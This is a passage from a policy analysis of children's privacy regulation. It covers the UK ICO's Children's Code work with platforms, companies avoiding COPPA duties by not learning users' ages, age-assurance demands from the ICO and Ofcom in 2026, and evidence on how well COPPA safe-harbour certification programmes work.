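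In late 2025 the ICO began asking Snap and Meta about the map features on Snapchat and Instagram, which let users share where they are. Snap promised a full review of its use of location data by the end of that year. In August 2026 the ICO reported improvements to location sharing on both apps, according to MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026). The ICO had also written to six large platforms in March about their age checks, and it had secured a commitment from Snapchat to tighten its own. Makers of mobile games had made early privacy commitments to the ICO as well.

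The sequence of events on location is fairly good evidence for the ICO's influence. The ICO raised a specific feature with two companies, one agreed to a review, and both then changed the feature. But 2026 also brought new British restrictions on children's social media. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), the culture department's guide to those restrictions, first appeared in June, two months before the ICO's announcement. A company facing an outright age limit has more reason than usual to look cooperative.

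According to the August update, the strategy has reached close to 5 million child users in total. This probably represents far fewer than 5 million children, because a child with accounts on several platforms counts as a user of each. In December 2025, the ICO reported figures of more than 3 million child users and at least 1 million children. Howse reported in *More scrutiny for platforms under UK privacy watchdog's work to guard children* (2026) that the ICO has extended the strategy by six months and intends to publish findings on its impact this winter.

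### What three companies said they would have done anyway

Dailymotion, a French video platform, made two changes after talking to the ICO. Before a child uploads a video, a pop-up now reminds them not to give away personal information. The company also wrote a summary of its terms and privacy policy in language a child can follow. The work took a few hours. Dailymotion told the ICO that it would have introduced some protections anyway, but later and in a different form, and that it had not thought of these particular changes.

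X, formerly Twitter, made larger changes. It stopped showing advertisements to under-18s, removed their option to share a precise location and opened a help centre for young users and their parents. X said it would have ended the advertising even without the code, to match its global policy. It could not say whether it would have made the other changes, because it reviews such features every year. The ICO classes X's changes as partly attributable to the code.

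The ICO's December update nonetheless says that advertising to children on X ended "following our intervention". That is the correct order of events, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the intervention caused the change. X may be understating the regulator's influence, but the ICO has published nothing that contradicts the company's account. The location change is more likely to be an effect of the Code, though X left that question open.

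Yubo, an app for meeting new people, also removed advertising for children. The ICO accepts that it did not directly cause this change, since the Code does not require the change and the ICO had not recommended it. Yubo said the general expectation of less advertising to children had let it act sooner, without much internal argument. Dailymotion similarly said of its own changes that direct contact with the regulator had helped persuade people inside the company that the work was urgent.

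The most believable effect described in these interviews is that changes happened sooner. Somebody at each company presumably already wanted the safeguard, and the regulator helped that person win the argument. This influence is real, but it depends on the company employing such a person, and it tends to favour changes that are easy to agree to. Dailymotion's pop-up, which has the clearest link to the ICO of anything in the review, cost almost nothing. X giving up advertising to teenagers sounds like the most expensive change, but the company says it had already decided to do it. Even that may have cost little. X's chief executive told the US Senate in 2024 that under 1% of its American users were aged 13 to 17.

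### Worldwide and UK-only changes

Dailymotion introduced its changes in Britain first and then everywhere else, which also helped it comply with European and American law. Starting in Britain suggests that the main pressure came from the UK code rather than from European or American law.

When platforms make changes worldwide, children outside Britain also get the Code's benefits, but researchers lose the best way to measure its effect. If Instagram had made teenage accounts private by default only in Britain, researchers could have compared British teenagers with Canadian ones. When both groups have the same default, that comparison shows no difference, even if the Code caused the whole change.

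A worldwide change does not prove that a company acted out of conviction, because keeping a separate British version of an app costs money and the company may expect other countries to copy the rule. For a cheap safeguard like a pop-up, one version for everyone is the obvious choice. A company has more reason to confine a change to the country that requires it if making the change everywhere would reduce advertising revenue or use.

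The clearest UK-only response is to leave the market. The app Frog decided to leave the UK while the ICO was asking about its location settings. Imgur, an image-sharing site, became unavailable in the UK during an ICO investigation, but the regulator still fined its owner in February 2026, according to Chambers' *Children's privacy enforcement intensifies*. The ICO says it can't tell how much its actions contributed to departures. It doesn't consider them a bad result because it had concerns about the platforms involved. That view is reasonable if children move to a safer service, but the ICO has not shown where they went.

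### Do companies protect the features that drive use?

The row for recommender systems stands out because it shows no changes on any of the seven platforms. A natural explanation is that companies will change features that are cheap to alter and peripheral, such as notices and location tags, but resist changing whatever keeps people using the product. Recommender systems are central to keeping people there, and on TikTok the feed they produce is more or less the product itself.

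The numbers alone are not enough to support that conclusion. In the other four areas, 14 of the 67 cases in which the ICO engaged with a platform led to a completed change. If each of the seven recommender cases had the same chance, there would be about a 20% probability of seeing no changes. If we also count planned changes, the total rises to 24 of 67, and the probability of seeing none falls to about 4%. Both estimates are rough because they treat the cases as independent, although the same companies appear in several areas.

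Another, more innocent explanation for the zero is that the ICO had not yet asked for any changes to recommender systems. Its early work on them consisted of a literature review, a method for assessing risk and questions about how the systems use personal data. It considered writing new guidance but decided that its existing guidance was good enough. By May 2025 it apparently had no list of demands for the seven platforms to accept or reject, whereas a platform with public profiles knew exactly what the ICO wanted.

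The ICO started with default settings because anyone with a phone can check them. Its tests had a small budget, part of which went on SIM cards. Working out why a feed showed a particular video to a 14-year-old requires data and documents that only the company has. The ICO found that letters worked well for simple matters it could see from outside, such as default settings, but that it needed its stronger powers for recommender systems.

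But the companies had some influence over how much evidence the ICO could gather. Two had refused the audits. In February 2025, the ICO opened an investigation into how TikTok uses the data of 13- to 17-year-olds to choose what they see. It sent TikTok an information notice, and TikTok appealed. TikTok did not have to hand over the requested information while the appeal was pending, and the ICO was still defending the case in December 2025.

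TikTok argued that the notice concerned data used for artistic, academic, literary or journalistic purposes, which British law protects more strongly. It used the same argument against an earlier ICO fine over under-13s, and lost. Three Upper Tribunal judges held in *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026) that the protection applies only if the purpose of the data use is itself artistic or journalistic, so helping to distribute other people's art is not enough. According to *Creative differences*, a commentary on the ruling by the law firm Slaughter and May, the key point is that the algorithm was "unaware of, and indifferent to" whether a video was art.

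That reasoning should make the appeal against the information notice very hard to win. According to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026), TikTok gave up its challenge to the fine in September 2026. The article also mentions the information notice but doesn't clearly separate the two cases, so it is unclear whether TikTok has dropped that appeal too.

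A company can appeal without having something to hide. The tribunal assigned three judges to the fine case because it raised a difficult or important point of law, so TikTok's argument was at least worth hearing. The other companies were also fairly forthcoming. Nearly all answered the ICO's written questions, and the two that refused an audit described their systems but would not let the regulator inspect them.

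Companies have given up some things that drive use, so the strong version of the hypothesis, that they never do, is wrong. In 2021, YouTube turned off autoplay for teenagers, a feature that exists to keep people watching. TikTok's limits on evening notifications must have reduced visits somewhat. Meta likewise gave up some use with private accounts.

Companies have changed defaults, including a few changes that somewhat reduced use of their products, when the rule was specific and an outsider could check the result with a test account. The Code is less specific about recommender systems, and outsiders can't easily check them. No platform is known to have changed its recommender system because of the ICO's strategy. Two refused audits and one appeal are weak evidence that the companies are deliberately protecting these systems, but better evidence that a regulator relying on voluntary access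 will learn about the most important part of a product last.

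## Avoiding a duty by not knowing which users are children

A company can also respond to a rule by trying not to be covered by it. Some duties in children's privacy law begin only when a company knows that a user is a child, so a company can try to avoid them by not finding out which users are children.

Scope avoidance means designing a product, or controlling what the company knows about its users, so that a duty does not apply, without breaking the text of the rule. It differs from a breach, in which the duty applies and the company fails to meet it. It also differs from leaving the market, because the company keeps its users and their revenue.

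Suppose an 11-year-old boy opens an account on an app with a false birth date, and the company that runs it makes no effort to check. The company has broken the law if the law requires it to find out his age, but not if the law applies only once it knows his age, even though the boy is treated the same in both cases. In practice, it is often hard to tell whether a company has broken a rule or legally avoided it, because a company that claims a rule doesn't apply to it may be wrong about the law.

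### COPPA's two triggers

COPPA covers services "directed to children" and general-audience services whose operators have actual knowledge that a user is a child. Anyone can judge whether a game is directed to children by looking at its cartoon characters and advertisements, and the developer's opinion doesn't settle the matter. Actual knowledge depends on what the company has found out, so the company has a good deal of control over whether it meets that test.

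A general-audience app with 10 million American users might introduce a reliable age check and find that 300,000 of them are under 13. It would then have to get their parents' consent or stop collecting the children's data, in addition to paying for the age check. A competitor that never checked would keep all its users and have no new duties. This can happen without anyone at the competitor planning it, because no manager there has a reason to propose an age check.

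There is also a middle category for services that are directed to children but do not target them as the main audience. According to the definitions in a 2019 court order that the FTC obtained against YouTube, such a service can ask for a visitor's age before it collects any data, then apply COPPA's protections only to visitors who say they are under 13, so a child who enters a false birth date to appear older does not get those protections.

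Without the actual-knowledge test, a company could be liable for every child it should have known about, and many websites would start checking the age of all their visitors, including adults. A small site could also be punished for a child it had no practical way of detecting. Congress wrote the words "actual knowledge" into the statute, and the legal blog Inside Privacy notes that the FTC has long rejected lower standards. But the test also gives companies a reason not to find out which of their users are children.

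### Children's apps that were "not directed at children"

In a 2018 study, researchers reported that most of the Android apps for children they examined might be violating COPPA. Many of the companies named in the study replied that COPPA did not cover them. AppCensus' *Our children’s apps aren’t directed at children*, by one of the researchers, examines three of these denials.

Tiny Lab Productions made Fun Kid Racing, a game with more than 10 million downloads. The company's chief executive said its games were "directed for families" because adults and teenagers played them too, although its website said the game's levels were designed specifically for children. Duolingo, a language-learning company, said it served a general audience. Miniclip's privacy policy said its services were not specifically targeted at children, even though the company appeared to belong to a COPPA safe-harbour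 programme.

All three companies had enrolled apps in Google's Designed for Families programme, which put the apps in the family section of its app store. Developers had to opt in and state that their apps complied with COPPA. The companies were therefore telling Google that their apps suited children while telling the press or their users that the apps were not aimed at children.

AppCensus was defending its own study, but most of its evidence here is the companies' public statements, which readers could check. Duolingo had the most plausible defence, since a language course also appeals to adults. But under FTC guidance, a service counts as directed to children if they are one of its target audiences, even if not the main one. Tiny Lab said that players entered a birth date and that it collected no data from those under 13. That defence could have worked under the middle category, but according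 to AppCensus it was untrue.

These denials look more like failed attempts at avoidance than successful ones. Whether an app is directed to children depends on facts that outsiders can see, so a developer can't escape COPPA by describing a children's racing game as a family game. But the denial is easy to make, and it may be enough for a small developer if the FTC never brings a case.

### YouTube's two descriptions of its audience

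The FTC and New York's attorney general brought a much larger case against Google and YouTube in 2019. They alleged that YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels and shown them targeted advertising without their parents' consent.

YouTube called itself a general-audience site, but Google and YouTube had pitched it to toy companies as a way to reach children. They told Mattel that YouTube led the top television channels in reaching children aged 6 to 11, and told Hasbro that YouTube was the website children visited most. According to the complaint, YouTube also told an advertising company that it had no users under 13, so its channels did not need to comply with COPPA. Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the allegations.

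The FTC's complaint treated individual YouTube channels, such as those run by toy companies, as services directed to children, and YouTube as an outside company collecting data from their viewers. *FTC, YouTube, and Kids’ Privacy*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the complaint did not describe YouTube as a whole as directed to children, though the sales pitches might suggest that it was. An outside company is liable only if it has actual knowledge that it is collecting data through a children's service. Inside Privacy reports that FTC officials said they would have had to prove that knowledge in court for each channel.

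The FTC had evidence of this knowledge. Several channel owners had told YouTube that their videos were for children, YouTube's rating system had identified some videos as children's content, and YouTube had manually reviewed others to feature in its separate YouTube Kids app. A platform that had never rated its videos or built a children's app would have been harder to sue. So the actual-knowledge test can leave a company that examines its content more exposed to legal action than one that doesn't.

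Under the settlement, YouTube had to build a system in which channel owners mark their content as directed to children. This went beyond COPPA's requirements for platforms, because YouTube now had to seek out the knowledge that made it liable. But the system relied on channel owners to label their videos honestly, and many earned money from the targeted advertising that a children's label would end. EPIC's *FTC YouTube Settlement Fails to Safeguard Children’s Privacy* (2019) records that Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner who voted against the settlement, thought it should also have required a "technological backstop".

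### Did "likely to be accessed" close the gap?

Whether the Children's Code applies to a service depends only on whether children are likely to use it, which a regulator can establish with a survey. Tiny Lab could not have escaped such a test by pointing to its adult players, nor could YouTube by calling itself a general-audience site.

The Code also expects a company that is not sure enough of individual users' ages to apply the Code's protections for children to everyone. In principle, this discourages platforms from remaining ignorant of users' ages, since they would have to switch off profiling for most adults too.

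Many platforms asked users for a birth date and treated the answer as true, so they had an age on record without knowing whether it was correct. The ICO found in 2025 that 17 platforms popular with children appeared to rely mainly on self-declaration. Children told the regulator that many platforms either didn't ask for a birth date or accepted only ages above the minimum, so a child could more or less work out what to enter.

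A child who gives a false birth date can also lose the protections meant for teenagers. If the 11-year-old claims to be 19, Instagram's private default for under-16s won't apply to him, although the Code covers both Instagram and him. The Code's broad test stopped companies from keeping a whole service outside the rules because they didn't know which users were children, but in practice they could still fail to protect children who had lied about their age.

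The ICO counters this by holding platforms to their own age limits. A company whose terms exclude children under 13 generally has no lawful basis for handling their data, so handling any such child's data may breach data protection law, whether or not the company knows about the child. The ICO relied on similar reasoning when it fined Reddit and the owner of Imgur. According to Slaughter and May's *Beyond the OSA / DSA* (2026), a key failure in both cases was setting an age restriction in the terms without an effective way to enforce it.

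Companies may be able to avoid a duty to children by removing an age restriction from their terms. Slaughter and May suggests that a business children are unlikely to visit may prefer to do this, because the restriction itself creates a legal risk. Its example is a pensions website, where the deletion harms nobody. On a website that a few children do visit, deleting the restriction could reduce the owner's legal risk without making any child safer.

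Flickr and BeFriend instead restricted their services to adults. The ICO's December 2025 update mentions no age checks to enforce this. If children can still sign up with a false date of birth, then by the ICO's own reasoning the Code still applies to both platforms despite their new terms.

### The 2026 letters on age checks

On 12 March 2026 the ICO wrote to TikTok, Snapchat, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, asking them to show how they kept out children below their minimum age. Its *Open letter to social media and video sharing platforms*, published the same day, said platforms should stop relying on self-declaration. It also rejected profiling (estimating a user's age from their activity), at least as platforms were then using it. The ICO suggested facial age estimation, digital identity and one-time photo matching instead, and expected the highest-risk services to work with it on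 improvements over the next two months.

On 21 May, the ICO concluded that some services were taking or considering further steps, but none had "introduced new, viable and privacy friendly age assurance solutions". It said it was ready to open formal investigations and impose penalties.

Ofcom had made a similar demand in March and published the answers on the same day in May. Snap, Snapchat's owner, made the most substantial commitment, promising to introduce what Ofcom calls highly effective age assurance for all its British users over the summer. This is consistent with the ICO's finding because Snap had not yet introduced the checks. Meta described improved AI tools for finding and removing under-13s' accounts. TikTok described its existing process and noted that no other service publishes quarterly figures on the suspected underage accounts it removes. Ofcom was not convinced that any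 of these companies would effectively keep under-13s out.

Ofcom (2026) found that 84% of British children aged 8 to 12 were using at least one of YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. That figure overstates the problem, because YouTube lets younger children use supervised accounts with a parent's consent, and Ofcom could not separate those from ordinary accounts. But Ofcom's data contain no similar explanation for TikTok, which 45% of underage children were using. The figure for Snapchat was 32%.

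Ofcom also told the government that the Online Safety Act did not explicitly require platforms to enforce their own minimum ages. A platform with a minimum age of 13 that admitted an 11-year-old could be breaking data protection law without breaking the Online Safety Act, the law most people would expect to apply. Ofcom said it would need a clearer legal basis to force companies to act.

Ofcom did have power over the related duty to protect children from harmful content. In July it opened an investigation into TikTok, focusing on the platform's use of age inference, another name for this kind of profiling. An Ofcom director said that inference was not among the effective methods in the regulator's guidance, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *TikTok's child safety measures* (2026). TikTok said it was confident that it met its obligations and that its technology was in line with that of its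 major competitors. The comparison may well be accurate, but it is a weak defence because Ofcom is dissatisfied with those competitors too.

According to MLex, the ICO was still considering further action against six high-risk services when it reported Snapchat's commitments in August. So five months after the letters, the public result was a set of promises from one company. In September, Ireland's media regulator opened an investigation into X's age checks and parental controls, its first enforcement under the country's Online Safety Code (McConvey, 2026, *Irish regulator opens investigation into X’s age assurance, parental controls*).

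### The platforms' reasons for not checking

Companies have reasons to be cautious about age checks other than avoiding a duty. To find the children among its users, a platform has to check adults as well. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October Ofcom backed four methods for enforcing the coming British age limit of 16 on social media, and that many adults will have to verify their age. Each method has its own drawbacks. Slaughter and May note that checks based on passports can exclude people who don't have one, while facial estimation uses sensitive biometric data and may be biased against some ethnic groups. The ICO, as a privacy regulator, requires any check to be proportionate and to collect as little data as possible.

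Errors in age checks also matter, especially close to the age limit. As an invented example, suppose a million people try to join a platform, of whom 50,000 are under 13. A check that catches 90% of the under-13s and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else would block 45,000 children under 13 and 47,500 people who are old enough to join, so just over half of those it blocked would be blocked by mistake. The 13-year-olds among them would find it hard to appeal, since many have no identity document. A real check might do better or worse, but when most applicants are old enough, even a low error rate can block many of them.

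MLex's *Over half of children would bypass age checks* (2026) reports on an ICO survey of more than 4,000 children and their parents, in which 52% of the children said they would try to bypass an age check. This reduces the benefit of a check, but it's a weak argument for continuing to ask for a birth date, which is about the easiest check to bypass.

Meta and some other companies argue that app stores should check age instead. Apple or Google would establish a user's age once, on the phone, and pass only an age range to each app. A family would then hand its documents to one company rather than a dozen. But children also reach platforms through web browsers and shared tablets, and much of the cost would move to Apple and Google. Ofcom said in May that it would report on whether safety measures in app stores could help.

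This proposal is hard to reconcile with a simple theory of deliberate ignorance. A signal from the app store that a user is 11 would probably give a platform actual knowledge under COPPA, so a company that only wanted to avoid knowing would not ask for one. Meta may prefer a duty that falls on all its competitors at once, or one that another company has to pay for. In either case, Meta probably objects to the cost of finding out users' ages at least as much as to knowing them.

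Roblox, a gaming platform, shows that large-scale checks are possible. It told Ofcom that it uses facial age checks, and it lets children chat only with people of similar ages, apart from trusted friends. But Roblox accepts users from the age of five and encourages under-13s to join. It could hardly claim not to know that it has young users, so it has much less to gain than TikTok or Instagram from not knowing which users are children.

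### Leaving the country

Imgur's departure from Britain during the ICO's investigation is the most extreme case. A service with no British users has no British children to protect, so withdrawing removes the duty for as long as the site stays away. The site also loses all its revenue from British users, and British adults lose access along with children.

Leaving the UK does not cancel past breaches, as the ICO said at the time. The fine on Imgur's owner, MediaLab, was £247,590, which was probably too small to drive a profitable service out of the country. The cost of building age checks for British users and the risk of further penalties may have mattered more, though the ICO's account doesn't establish the company's reasons.

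Few large platforms could make the same choice. Instagram and TikTok earn too much in Britain to leave over age checks, and their users and advertisers would notice immediately. Such companies would much rather stay and not know their users' ages than leave. A regulator that rules out not knowing should expect the big platforms to comply or go to court, and some small ones to leave.

### When companies stay just outside a threshold

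When a legal threshold depends on facts a company controls, companies tend to stay just outside it if that costs less than complying. For example, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok all set their minimum age at 13, the age at which COPPA's protections end. Newer platforms may have partly been copying older ones, but the platforms enforced the limit mainly by asking children their age. The size thresholds in AI laws also depend partly on a company's own choices.

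The British record complicates this finding. If the wording of the American law were the main reason companies don't know which users are children, the Code should have produced much better age checks, because it gives companies no legal advantage for not knowing. Yet the ICO was still asking for better checks more than four years after the Code took effect. Weak enforcement probably explains part of this. Slaughter and May say the ICO preferred education and engagement to enforcement, and made allowance for the technology available at the time. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid age checks, which annoy new users and remove existing ones, and the Code left those reasons in place.

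The finding would be weaker if a large general-audience platform introduced effective age checks in the United States without an order or a new law, because the platform would be taking on COPPA duties it could have avoided. It would also be weaker if surveys showed that under-13s were still equally common on the same platforms in Britain and America after British regulators had enforced their rules firmly for several years, because that would suggest the wording of the threshold matters very little.

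Snapchat may provide an early test of this finding. Snap promised its new age checks to British users, and Ofcom says the grooming protections that depend on those checks apply only in the UK. If Snap completes the checks in Britain but still relies on American users to state their own ages, that would fit the finding, although pressure from British regulators could produce the same result. If Snap voluntarily extends the checks to America, that would be evidence against the finding.

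## Industry-run certification under COPPA

A company that accepts that COPPA covers it can deal with the FTC directly or pay to join a COPPA safe-harbour programme, an FTC-approved private scheme that checks its own members' compliance. Frontier AI has no major equivalent yet, but these programmes have operated for more than 20 years and give some idea of how one might work.

### How a programme works

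The private body writes its own rules and sends them to the FTC with a comparison of each rule with the matching part of the COPPA rule. It also explains its business model and how it will check members. The FTC invites public comments and must decide within 180 days. According to Winston & Strawn's *FTC Approves Sixth COPPA Safe Harbor Program* (2014), some commenters doubted that a programme called kidSAFE could enforce its rules, and kidSAFE modified its plans in response.

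Suppose a small studio that makes a colouring game for six-year-olds pays a programme's fee and undergoes the annual review of its privacy and security practices. If the studio breaks the rules, the eCFR lists several ways the programme can discipline it, including public reporting, compensation for consumers and referring repeat offenders to the FTC. A programme needs only one of these, or something equally effective, so it doesn't have to adopt a policy of referring anyone to the FTC.

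In return, the studio counts as complying with COPPA while it follows the programme's rules, and it gets some protection even if it breaks them. The FTC can still investigate, but it must consider the studio's history in the programme, whether it fixed the problem and whether the programme disciplined it. When the FTC approved a programme run by Aristotle International in 2012, it said members would mostly face the programme's own procedures "in lieu of formal FTC investigation and law enforcement". The programmes use this protection to attract members. kidSAFE's *FTC Approved COPPA Safe Harbor* offers certified products "deemed compliance" status.

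### The certifier's conflict of interest

A certifier's income comes from the companies it certifies. If it tells the colouring-game studio to remove a profitable advertising tool, the studio can switch to a more lenient programme or leave certification altogether. Some certifiers are businesses, such as TRUSTe, which the law firm King & Spalding described in 2017 as a for-profit organisation that certifies members for a yearly fee. A certifier may also sell advice to the companies it inspects, and then has to judge whether its own advice was good.

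The certifiers reply that other safeguards keep them honest. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which runs one of the programmes, told the FTC that conflicts of interest are not inherent in the system and pointed to the FTC's "robust" oversight. The Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) said it charges members only for the review and doesn't require them to buy anything else. This removes the conflict created by selling advice, but CARU still loses a fee whenever a member leaves.

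Reputation might also restrain a certifier, since a seal that everyone distrusts is worth little. But parents can't easily tell a strict seal from a lenient one, because they can't see what the game sends from their child's phone. The studio is also buying legal protection, which a lenient programme provides for as long as the FTC approves it.

### Testing 5,855 children's apps

Researchers can observe what data an app sends. *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) tested 5,855 popular free Android apps for children, all from Google's Designed for Families programme. In response, Tiny Lab and other developers denied that COPPA covered them.

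The researchers modified the Android system to log each time an app accessed sensitive data, such as the phone's location. A second tool recorded the app's internet traffic, including most encrypted traffic. Each app ran for ten minutes while software tapped and swiped at random. The software couldn't give parental consent, so if its random tapping made an app send the phone's location, a child could presumably trigger this without consent too.

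About 57% of the apps were potentially violating COPPA. Some 4.8% shared location or contact information without consent, and 40% sent identifiers or other personal information without standard encryption. Nearly 19% of the apps sent persistent identifiers to advertising or analytics companies whose terms banned the use of their software in children's apps. These identifiers are numbers that let a company recognise the same phone across different apps.

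Reyes and colleagues suspected that many violations were accidental. Developers build apps partly from other companies' ready-made software, and often don't know what it collects or how to switch off tracking. Facebook's software, for example, had a setting for marking an app as made for children. Of the 1,280 apps that used this software, 836 never sent the setting and 342 set it to "false".

The researchers identified potential violations, and only a case-by-case investigation could establish liability. COPPA lets a company collect persistent identifiers without consent for its internal operations, which include showing advertisements based on the app rather than the child. The researchers could see an identifier reach an advertising company, but they had to infer its probable use from the company's terms and business model. Other exemptions might also apply in ways they couldn't see. The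 evidence on location is stronger, because COPPA always requires parental consent for collecting precise location.

The method could also miss violations. In a trial on 401 apps, the random tapping missed 39% of the screens that a human tester found. Any violation behind a login page or a puzzle would probably have gone unrecorded.

### How the certified apps compared

The researchers then looked for apps certified by any of the seven safe-harbour programmes. Only two published lists, so the researchers searched the web for seals and mentions in privacy policies, and found 237 apps. The encryption figure for certified apps below comes from adding up the study's counts for each programme, and may not cover exactly the same data as the overall figure.

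| What the apps sent | Certified apps (237) | All apps (5,855) |
|---|---|---|
| Precise location from GPS | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Email address | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Name or hardware address of the Wi-Fi hotspot | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Any location or contact information | 10.1% | 4.8% |
| Identifiers to companies that ban use in children's apps | 32.9% | 18.8% |
| Personal data without standard encryption | 32.5% | 40.0% |

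Reyes and colleagues concluded that the certified apps were not appreciably better than the others and might be worse, and that industry self-regulation appeared to be ineffective. The certified apps did somewhat better on encryption but were clearly more likely to send identifiers to companies that didn't want children's data.

The first half of that conclusion is fairly safe, but the sample is too small to say much more. The 3.4% for precise location represents eight of the 237 apps. Even if the sample were random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 6.5%, and it wasn't random, because the researchers included only the apps they could find.

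Apps by the same developer also tend to share code, so one company can change a result. Tiny Lab made 81 of the 184 apps in the full set that sent precise location. Without its apps, the overall rate falls from 3.1% to about 1.8%, which makes the certified apps look much worse by comparison.

The programmes also differed enough that the average across all seven is a poor guide to any one of them. Ten of the 24 TRUSTe-certified apps in the sample sent location or contact information, compared with one of CARU's 66. Across all the programmes, 24 certified apps did so, a rate of 10.1%, which falls to 6.6% without TRUSTe's apps. TRUSTe's 24 apps came from seven companies, so its high rate may reflect a few bad members more than a lax certifier.

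The comparison also doesn't show how certification changed the apps. A studio has little reason to pay for a seal if its game collects no data, and more if the game has advertising and user accounts. Certified apps may therefore have started out worse and improved to roughly the average. Testing the same apps before and after certification would help answer this, but the study tested them only after. It does show that a parent who chose a certified app in 2018 had little reason to expect better privacy.

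### What later audits found

Three of the same researchers took part in a larger test in 2023, reported in *The Effect of Platform Policies on App Privacy Compliance* (Alomar, Reardon and colleagues). It covered 7,377 children's apps and used similar methods. The share sending Android's advertising identifier had fallen from 59% in the earlier study to 8.8%, and the share sending precise or approximate location had fallen from about 3% to 0.1%. Fewer than 1% sent personal data without standard encryption, down from 40%.

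The 2023 test, unlike the earlier one, included apps outside Designed for Families, but that difference is unlikely to explain such large falls. Alomar and colleagues mainly credit Google, which had banned children's apps from collecting the advertising identifier and limited the advertising software they could use. Google can remove apps from its store. In a survey completed by only 53 of the 2,378 developers invited by email, 40% said their app could be removed if they didn't use the privacy settings.

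Google also has a stake in what it inspects. Its system software sent the advertising identifier to its analytics service from about 9% of the apps, and the 8.8% figure excludes these transmissions. Google also let software suppliers certify their own compliance, and some approved advertising software collected the identifier even when developers had configured it correctly.

Developers could display a badge promising that they followed Google's rules, but apps with the badge were only slightly less likely to send personal data than those without it (about 10% compared with about 13%). Among apps with Google's separate "Teacher Approved" badge, about 4% sent personal data. Outside review may have helped lower that rate, or teachers may have preferred apps with less advertising. The study doesn't report results for safe-harbour members separately, so we can't tell from it whether certified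 apps improved faster than others.

The newest official audit, which is broader, took place in November 2025, when 27 privacy authorities examined 876 websites and apps used by children and compared them with a similar exercise in 2015 (Global Privacy Enforcement Network [GPEN], 2026). Marketing-Interactive's *Children's privacy at greater risk as apps collect more personal data* reports that more of the services were collecting personal data than a decade earlier, and that key safeguards remained inconsistent. This does not necessarily contradict the improvement in Android apps, because the audit also covered social media, shopping and video services. Collecting data is also not in itself a violation if a parent has consented.

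### The removal of Aristotle

In August 2021 the FTC announced that it had removed Aristotle from its list of approved programmes, the first removal in two decades. Earlier that year the FTC had warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members well enough. The FTC found Aristotle's reply inadequate, and FTC staff said they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on 1 June, before the commissioners had to vote. Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said there was a "clear conflict of interest" when companies fund the bodies that police them.

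Aristotle denied failing to enforce its standards. In a statement carried by MLex's *Aristotle International says it respected COPPA privacy rules* (2021), it said it withdrew for business reasons, because it had only two clients left. That small number is consistent with the 2018 study, which found only one app that Aristotle had certified. A rival certifier, PRIVO, welcomed the removal and met congressional staff to argue for keeping safe harbours in any new law. Strict certifiers have a reason to want lenient ones gone, since both sell the same legal protection.

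The FTC has shown that it will push out a programme with almost no members, but it is less clear whether the agency would do the same to one with hundreds of certified products. Aristotle's departure reduced the number of programmes from seven to six, and the FTC still counted six in 2025.

The FTC's list of COPPA cases also includes one against Miniclip, the games company that had denied targeting children. The FTC alleged that Miniclip kept claiming to belong to CARU's certification programme after CARU had ended its membership. Acting on such claims protects the value of the seal, but the case doesn't show how the FTC treats a current member that mishandles children's data.

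### What the 2025 rule requires

The amended COPPA rule requires the programmes to disclose more, mostly to the FTC. Since July 2025 each programme has had to publish a list of its members and every product it has certified, and update it every six months. In a yearly report to the FTC, it must name its members and any that have left, state whether it sells them other services, and include the complaints it has received about violations of its guidelines. The report must also describe each disciplinary action and how the programme decides whom to discipline. From April 2028 each programme must also report every three years on the technology it uses to assess members.

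The first member lists and annual reports were due in 2025, before the main deadline for companies of 22 April 2026, according to Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement*. The FTC estimated that the additions to the annual report would take each programme only about 50 hours a year.

The public lists may turn out to be the most useful change. Researchers no longer have to search for seals, so they can repeat the 2018 comparison with nearly complete lists and see whether some programmes do better than others. PRIVO's *Understanding New COPPA Amendments* supports the lists and says the company had called for more transparency for years.

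In its notice of the 2025 rule, the FTC explained why it rejected several stronger measures. It did not require programmes to publish their assessments of members, because these can contain confidential information and publication might discourage programmes from recording problems. It also declined to set minimum technical standards or add rules on conflicts of interest, saying that the new reports would help it monitor the programmes.

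A programme also doesn't have to report a problem individually if the member fixes it promptly and the programme decides not to discipline the member. ESRB had argued that reporting every small correction would drive companies away. That concern is reasonable, but the exemption makes the reports harder to interpret. If a programme reports no discipline, its members may be careful, they may have corrected their mistakes without being disciplined, or the programme may not have looked very hard. The FTC receives the assessment results only as an aggregate summary, which the public doesn't see.

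### The conditions for credible certification

One argument for certification is that the FTC can't inspect every company covered by COPPA each year. It estimates that there are about 6,140, at least 94% of them small, with 430 more each year. A certifier can review a game before launch and have a mistake corrected within days, while a formal case may take years. Certifiers can also offer expertise that small developers lack. In the survey by Alomar and colleagues, 64% of developers found it challenging to configure other companies' software for compliance, and many wanted access to experts.

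The programmes' reach has been modest. TRUSTe's chief executive said in 2017 that the company had certified only 20 companies for COPPA. Their expertise is also limited, since kidSAFE told the FTC that safe-harbour bodies were not competent to review members' security programmes. Automated testing has become cheap. With eight phones, Reyes and colleagues could test about 1,000 apps a day and finish their whole sample in a week. Certifiers would still have work to do, because software can't judge whether a consent form is clear or whether a company really deletes old data.

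Certification would be more credible if programmes published what they found. The FTC's concern about trade secrets is reasonable for internal documents but much weaker for the data an app sends, which anyone with the right equipment can record. A programme could publish the results of its tests on that data and keep the rest of its assessment private.

Inspections would also need to be partly random. A company that knows when its annual review is coming can prepare for it, and apps change quickly. Between the two rounds of testing in 2023, a few months apart, 172 of the 828 apps that had sent personal data released versions that stopped sending some of it. An update can also add tracking, and an annual review might not catch it for months. The certifier should therefore download the app from the store, as a parent would, without warning the company.

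The payment problem is harder to fix. Companies could pay into a common fund and the FTC could assign each company a certifier, so that a strict certifier wouldn't lose its next fee. The same arrangement would be worth considering for the outside evaluators that AI companies choose and pay themselves. But COPPA certification is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its assigned certifier can leave. The fund would work much better if membership were compulsory, or if companies outside the programmes faced a serious risk of investigation.

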